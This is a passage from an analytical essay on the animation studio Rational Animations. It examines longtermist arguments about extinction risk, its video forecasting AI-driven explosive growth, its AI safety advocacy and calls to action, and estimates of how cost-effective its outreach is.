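Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 1% of 6v, or six years of life at today's scale. The 2021 script valued the same cut at 10 million years. The figures differ because humanity would last another five centuries or so on average at a one-in-six risk per century, while a billion-year future requires a risk of about one in 10 million per century. Writer used both the high risk and the long future in the same argument, but they are compatible only if the risk falls enormously.

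Thorstad calls the idea that the risk will fall the "time of perils hypothesis". The table applies the same model to Ord's figure. It shows how many years of life, at today's scale, a one-point cut in this century's risk is worth, depending on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterward.

| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 1 century | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
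|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (the risk never falls) | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 200 years | 6 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 1.9 million years | 1,300 years |

Bostrom's 10 million years appears in one cell, where the danger ends after this century and almost no risk remains. Other changes to the model help less. Thorstad finds that if the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by a tenth in *every* future century adds only five-ninths of a century. If each century's value grows with the square of its number, so that the tenth century is worth 100 times the first, reducing this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries.

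Thorstad doubts most of the reasons why the risk might fall. Longtermists rarely explain how growing wiser would let humanity reduce the risk a thousandfold. A united world would care about everyone's safety, while a nation cares mainly about its own. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so being responsible for all of humanity would make the problem less than seven times as important to either government. An economist's argument that richer societies spend more on safety treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people worried about existential risk blame new technology. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, and concludes in the 2022 version that the arguments that don't rely on AI are too weak.

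The 2022 video's third argument gives a slight reason to expect risk to fall eventually, although Writer offers it as evidence of influence and doesn't discuss later risk. If new dangers come from rapid growth, they cannot keep appearing for 50 centuries, because 2% annual growth for that long would multiply the economy by 10⁴³. Ten centuries would multiply it by about 400 million, which is harder to rule out. Once people live around many distant stars, a single accident is also unlikely to kill them all. But growth could stop while humanity is still on one planet with all its most dangerous inventions, in which case the risk might not fall at all.

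A longtermist can also reply that the hypothesis only needs to be possible. If there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to one in 10 million after this century, a one-point cut is worth at least 1% of 10 million years, or 100,000 years, compared with six years in the steady-risk model. I find this reply fairly convincing, because a 1% chance is not so small that relying on it is fanatical. It leaves Thorstad's algebra as a good objection to the 2021 script's reasoning but a weaker one to longtermism as a whole. In a companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that longtermists also ignore background risk and neglect population dynamics. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), calls Thorstad's criticism thoughtful but rejects the claim that fixing these errors badly weakens the longtermist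 case.

Preventing extinction remains valuable even if the risk never falls, since six years of life for 8 billion people is 48 billion life-years. But the benefit is no longer large enough to justify any cost. Thorstad gives the example of reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its current level. On the steady-risk model, that is worth a trillionth of a century of humanity's existence, or about ten months of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

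Since 2025 MacAskill has worked on improving the futures in which humanity survives, an option the 2021 video omits. In expected value terms, this could matter more than survival. Eliminating a one-in-six risk of catastrophe raises the chance of surviving from five-sixths to one, which increases the expected value of the future by 20%. Making the surviving futures twice as good increases it by 100%. However, nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad, while people disagree about which values or institutions would make a future twice as good. Those improvements would also have to last, and the viewer's doubt about predicting the distant future applies much more strongly to them than to extinction.

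## AI safety as a cause and what viewers are asked to do

Preventing extinction is worth most if the danger is concentrated in this century. In his script for Rational Animations' *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* (2022), Barnett argues that AI makes this century special. Most of the video is about economic growth and when AI will be able to do human work. The danger comes up only in the last chapter, which starts almost 28 minutes in.

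### Why growth might explode

Barnett begins by pointing out that most change is recent. Isaac Asimov's catalogue of inventions and discoveries starts in 4 million BC, yet 553 of its 694 pages cover the years since 1500. The world economy now grows by 2% to 4% a year, while for most of history people lived much as their grandparents had. Someone who expects the next 50 years to resemble the last 50 is extrapolating from an unusual period. Barnett compares such a person to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that England's growing population would end in famine just as food was about to become more plentiful.

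The explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop. People have ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better technology then supports more people, who have more ideas. Suppose each person comes up with ideas at a fixed rate, so that technology improves faster when there are more people. Suppose also that population rises in step with technology, because families turn any surplus into more children. Then

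> growth rate = a constant × current size

Here the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which economists call hyperbolic growth, whereas under exponential growth the rate stays constant.

Barnett illustrates this with a pile of gold. It holds one piece at midnight, two at noon, four at 6 PM, eight at 9 PM and sixteen at 10:30 PM. The next doubling takes 45 minutes, though someone watching at 10:30 would probably expect it to take an hour and a half. The number of pieces is 24 divided by the hours left until the next midnight, so with one minute to go there are 1,440, and at midnight the formula gives infinity. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that hyperbolic growth fits the long-run record better than exponential growth. In 2020 David Roodman fitted such a curve to the data and found that it reached infinity around 2047.

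Barnett tells viewers not to take that date seriously, because physical resources are limited and the ancient data are unreliable. A more basic problem is that the loop seems to have broken. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, and economic growth has slowed since then. Families no longer have more children as their incomes rise, so a richer world doesn't automatically produce more people to come up with ideas.

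AI could restore the loop. Barnett first imagines the duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, a machine that copies an adult with all their memories and skills. It would remove the 18 years and the expense of raising and educating a worker. AI that could do human jobs would have much the same effect, because a company could add workers by buying computers, and those workers would earn money for more computers. The AI workers might also think faster than people and improve their own software.

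The argument works only if AI replaces people in nearly everything. If AIs doing research had ideas a thousand times faster but still waited for humans to build factories and run clinical trials, those slow steps would limit overall progress. One viewer complained that the video skips over how governments and the public would react and how scarce resources might limit growth after the first burst. Barnett says that strict controls could prevent the duplicator from causing a population explosion, but doesn't ask how likely similar controls on AI would be.

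### When the forecasters expected it

Barnett uses a report by Cotra, who estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI able to automate research and development. The computing needed for training depends on the size of the model and how much trial and error it needs. Cotra based the size on the human brain, guessing that current algorithms were about a tenth as efficient.

The amount of trial and error is much harder to guess. An AI might learn as quickly as a child and need the equivalent of 20 years' experience, or as slowly as evolution and need hundreds of trillions of lifetimes. Cotra thought both extremes unlikely and spread her probabilities over the possibilities between them. She then projected computer prices and economic growth forward and arrived at a roughly 50% chance by 2052.

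The report could turn a guess about how efficiently machines learn into a date, but most of the uncertainty in that date came from the guess. The two extremes differ by a factor of at least 100 trillion. Between 1950 and 2010, the price of computation fell by a factor of 100 billion, or tenfold every five and a half years. Even at that pace, computation would take about 76 years to become cheaper by a factor of 100 trillion, and progress has been slower since 2010.

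Barnett also cites a 2016 survey of AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 2061. Others were asked when AI would automate all human labor, and their median answer was 2136. The questions are nearly the same, so the 75-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion.

A viewer commenting under the script objected that even if human-level AI is possible, deep learning may not be the way to get there. Barnett argues in the video that Cotra's date is a soft upper bound, since a better method would only make AI arrive sooner. The viewer pointed out that this holds only if someone finds the better method before 2052. The viewer is right, so Cotra's model can't rule out a long delay by itself. A defender of the video asked why AI that could already write essays and 30 lines of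 code should stop short of writing books or 10,000 lines.

Events since the video's release have given more weight to the defender's question than to the objection. Within weeks of the release, Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040. When researchers repeated the survey in 2023, the two median dates had moved to 2047 and 2116. By late 2026 AI was writing large programs and proving new mathematical theorems, and Barnett had listed proving theorems among the abilities of a human-level AI. AI still falls short of doing nearly all human work, and explosive economic growth has not begun. But the 2052 forecast predates most of this progress and is probably too late.

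### From an important century to a good cause

The script's argument about scale is very strong. If AI arrives this century, Barnett says, people's choices now could affect billions of years of history. The argument that AI might make that history go badly is much shorter. Barnett compares the arrival of AI to the arrival of humans, which was not good for other animals, and says nobody can guarantee that AI will share human values. Viewers must go to Miles's channel to learn why an AI built by people might not share their values.

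On tractability, Barnett says only that misaligned AI raises technical challenges and calls for more research, without describing that research or saying whether it is working. Barnett never mentions neglectedness, although it was probably the easiest part of the case to make in 2022. 80,000 Hours estimated that year that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, and that spending on it had been around $50 million in 2020.

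By the formula for comparing causes, AI safety was some 4,000 times as neglected as development aid. An extra $1 million would have raised AI safety's $50 million by 2%, but it would have raised the $201 billion that governments gave in development aid in 2022 by only about 0.0005%. AI safety's funding and staff have grown since, but even if spending were now ten times as high, the ratio would still be about 400. At equal scale, AI safety could then be up to 400 times less tractable than development aid and still be the better use of a dollar. It is hard to say whether it is that much less tractable, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a piece of AI research prevented, whereas economists can test the effects of a cash transfer within a few years.

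The same viewer asked what follows from the century's importance, and whether it would matter if it were only the 17th most important. The defender replied that donors should give now instead of investing the money to give later. The main alternative, patient philanthropy, lets a fund grow until an unusually good opportunity appears. The viewer wasn't convinced, since each century needs some money and nobody can know in advance how much.

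A century's rank in importance doesn't settle whether to give now, because if the 16 more important centuries are all in the past, the 17th is the best one donors can still fund. A donor needs to compare a dollar spent now with the larger sum it could become. At a 5% return after inflation, $1 grows to about $11 in 50 years, so giving now is better if today's opportunities are more than 11 times as good as those in 50 years. Extinction would favor giving now, because it would leave the fund with nobody to help. Explosive growth would make an investor much richer, but perhaps only after the chance to influence how people build AI had passed. The defender's conclusion is therefore reasonable for somebody who already accepts the forecasts and thinks that money can reduce the risk, but the video argues mainly for the forecasts.

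### What the channel asks of viewers

Barnett ends by saying that "perhaps the only appropriate emotion is vigilance" and that people have a responsibility to make sure things go right, but the script doesn't tell viewers how. In the video's description, Rational Animations recommends Karnofsky's essays and Cotra's report and links to Miles's channel. The studio also invites viewers to its Discord chat server and accepts financial support through Patreon, Ko-fi, paid channel memberships and cryptocurrency.

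The poverty video makes much more specific requests. Liu and Writer attached a GiveDirectly fundraiser to the YouTube page, with a goal of $100,000 by the end of the year. The narrator asks viewers to donate, sign up for the charity's newsletter or share the video, and adds that even small gifts show politicians that the public supports cash aid. At GiveWell's figure of about $1,200 per household, $100,000 would reach 83 households. It would help them, though the sum is one two-millionth of the $200 billion that the video's plan would need. Neither the studio nor GiveDirectly appears to have published how much the fundraiser raised.

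Of these two videos, the one about the larger stakes asks less of viewers. This is partly because a charity that hands out cash can use any sum from anybody, while most viewers can't do AI safety research. Writer had also decided early on not to send viewers to the communities where they might have learned what else they could do.

In 2021, Writer promised never to advertise the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, and to avoid even linking directly to them if the channel became big. The promise appeared under the heading "Eternal Septembers", a phrase that dates from 1993, when newcomers began joining Usenet discussion groups faster than they could learn the customs, and kept coming. Writer was willing to credit authors, but thought that a forum advertised for its "cool people" would soon turn into Reddit.

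Forum members also worried about the movement's reputation. One feared that rationality antagonizes people who would then turn against effective altruism too. Another quoted a warning that broad outreach is hard to reverse because a bad first message can stay in people's minds for years. After the first longtermism video, a critic asked Writer to consider who might be put off effective altruism altogether by the videos. This critic found some earlier titles clickbaity and couldn't tell whether the content was serious science.

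Writer responded by changing titles and thumbnails and removing effective altruism from the channel's description. The videos would mention topics such as longtermism only when necessary, and would probably never mention the movement. Writer said this made it possible to improve "with a lighter heart", since a bad video could now do less damage. But Writer expected to relax the rules later to have more impact. In April 2025, vidIQ (2025) recorded a channel description that still promoted "altruistic causes", with a particular focus on AI safety, and did not mention effective altruism.

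The policy was sensible for a beginner, but it didn't fit well with Open Philanthropy's hope that its grants would bring more people into a community, because viewers can't easily join a movement they don't know exists.

By 2023, AI safety was becoming Rational Animations' highest priority, according to a hiring post, which also said that its videos would soon contain "many more calls to action". The studio wanted to hire someone to help viewers study. After watching a video, people would join the Discord server, where the new employee would talk to the most interested ones, suggest reading, and organize book clubs or weekly study groups. This would give viewers a next step without flooding other people's forums.

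Rational Animations later gave viewers the option of political campaigning. It partnered with ControlAI to make *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), which follows AI from today's chatbots to machines far smarter than all of humanity. At least one of the studio's collaborations with ControlAI led viewers to email their political representatives. Almost anyone can do this, unlike research, and a campaign can count the emails.

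### Evidence of an effect

The studio had over 150,000 subscribers at the time of the 2023 hiring post, and vidIQ counted 351,000 in April 2025. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* listed 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views in August 2026. About 16% of those views, or 5.5 million, came from a clip of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, that Writer posted years before the animated videos. Writer said in 2021 that most of the channel's audience at the time came from such older clips.

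A lecturer who teaches a class on the psychology of effective altruism has assigned many of the videos. The viewer who questioned the century's importance found the argument as unconvincing as they had expected, but said that without the video they would have read Karnofsky's series months later or not at all. Another viewer got lost about halfway through and thought the material would have worked better as three shorter videos.

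The most systematic estimate comes from Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. They compared AI safety channels by the attention each one gets for its money:

> quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The audience score is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or relevant skills. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important point, compared with an average video by Miles. The message score runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Where creators didn't send their own data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

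Rational Animations came eighth, with or without the quality scores, mainly because of its cost. The studio confirmed spending $4,395,132, which according to Abramovitch is more than all the other channels combined. A commenter who counted views instead of watch time put it ninth out of ten, at about five views per dollar.

Many of the other inputs are rough. Miles replied that the estimate had overstated his funding about threefold and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. By his calculation, he was 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as the estimate implied. The audience scores are partly subjective. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4, so raising the studio's score to match his would triple its result. The studio's low rank before audience scores are applied is better supported, because it depends mostly on a cost that the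 studio confirmed, although the share watched may still be wrong.

An even bigger limitation is that minutes of attention are not good in themselves. One commenter compared them to the number of mosquito nets a charity hands out, rather than the malaria cases it prevents. GiveWell can estimate how many lives nets save because researchers have run trials. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, described a first step toward a similar estimate for media. The organization surveys people about AI before and after they see an article or video, and finds that about 22% change their minds and don't change them back. Those people may still not donate or pursue a career in the field.

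The share of viewers who act on a video varies widely. Kurzgesagt, a much larger animation channel, once linked a longtermist video to an article by 80,000 Hours. The video's 4.2 million views led to 3,134 clicks and 85 newsletter subscriptions. At those rates, a Rational Animations video with 500,000 views would produce about 370 clicks and 10 subscriptions. Siliconversations, a small channel, got about 2,000 emails to politicians from 80,000 views, or one for every 40. A commenter who had talked to ControlAI's staff said this was many more emails than one of ControlAI's collaborations with Rational Animations produced, even though Rational Animations has a bigger audience. The commenter attributed the difference to Siliconversations devoting its entire video to the request, so a specific and insistent appeal may matter more than reach.

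The evidence on careers is even thinner. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all of them at social gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Miles also narrates for Rational Animations, but nobody in the account credited the studio with their career. The sample was small and came from a city with many AI researchers. A commenter also noted that Miles had been almost the only person making such videos for years.

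The studio might not need to bring many people into AI safety to justify its spending. If 44 viewers entered the field who otherwise wouldn't have, its total spending would come to about $100,000 per person. Those 44 would be about one in every 10,000 subscribers, and a survey of subscribers would probably miss such a small share. A survey of people who recently started working on AI safety could find them by asking what they watched before they applied.
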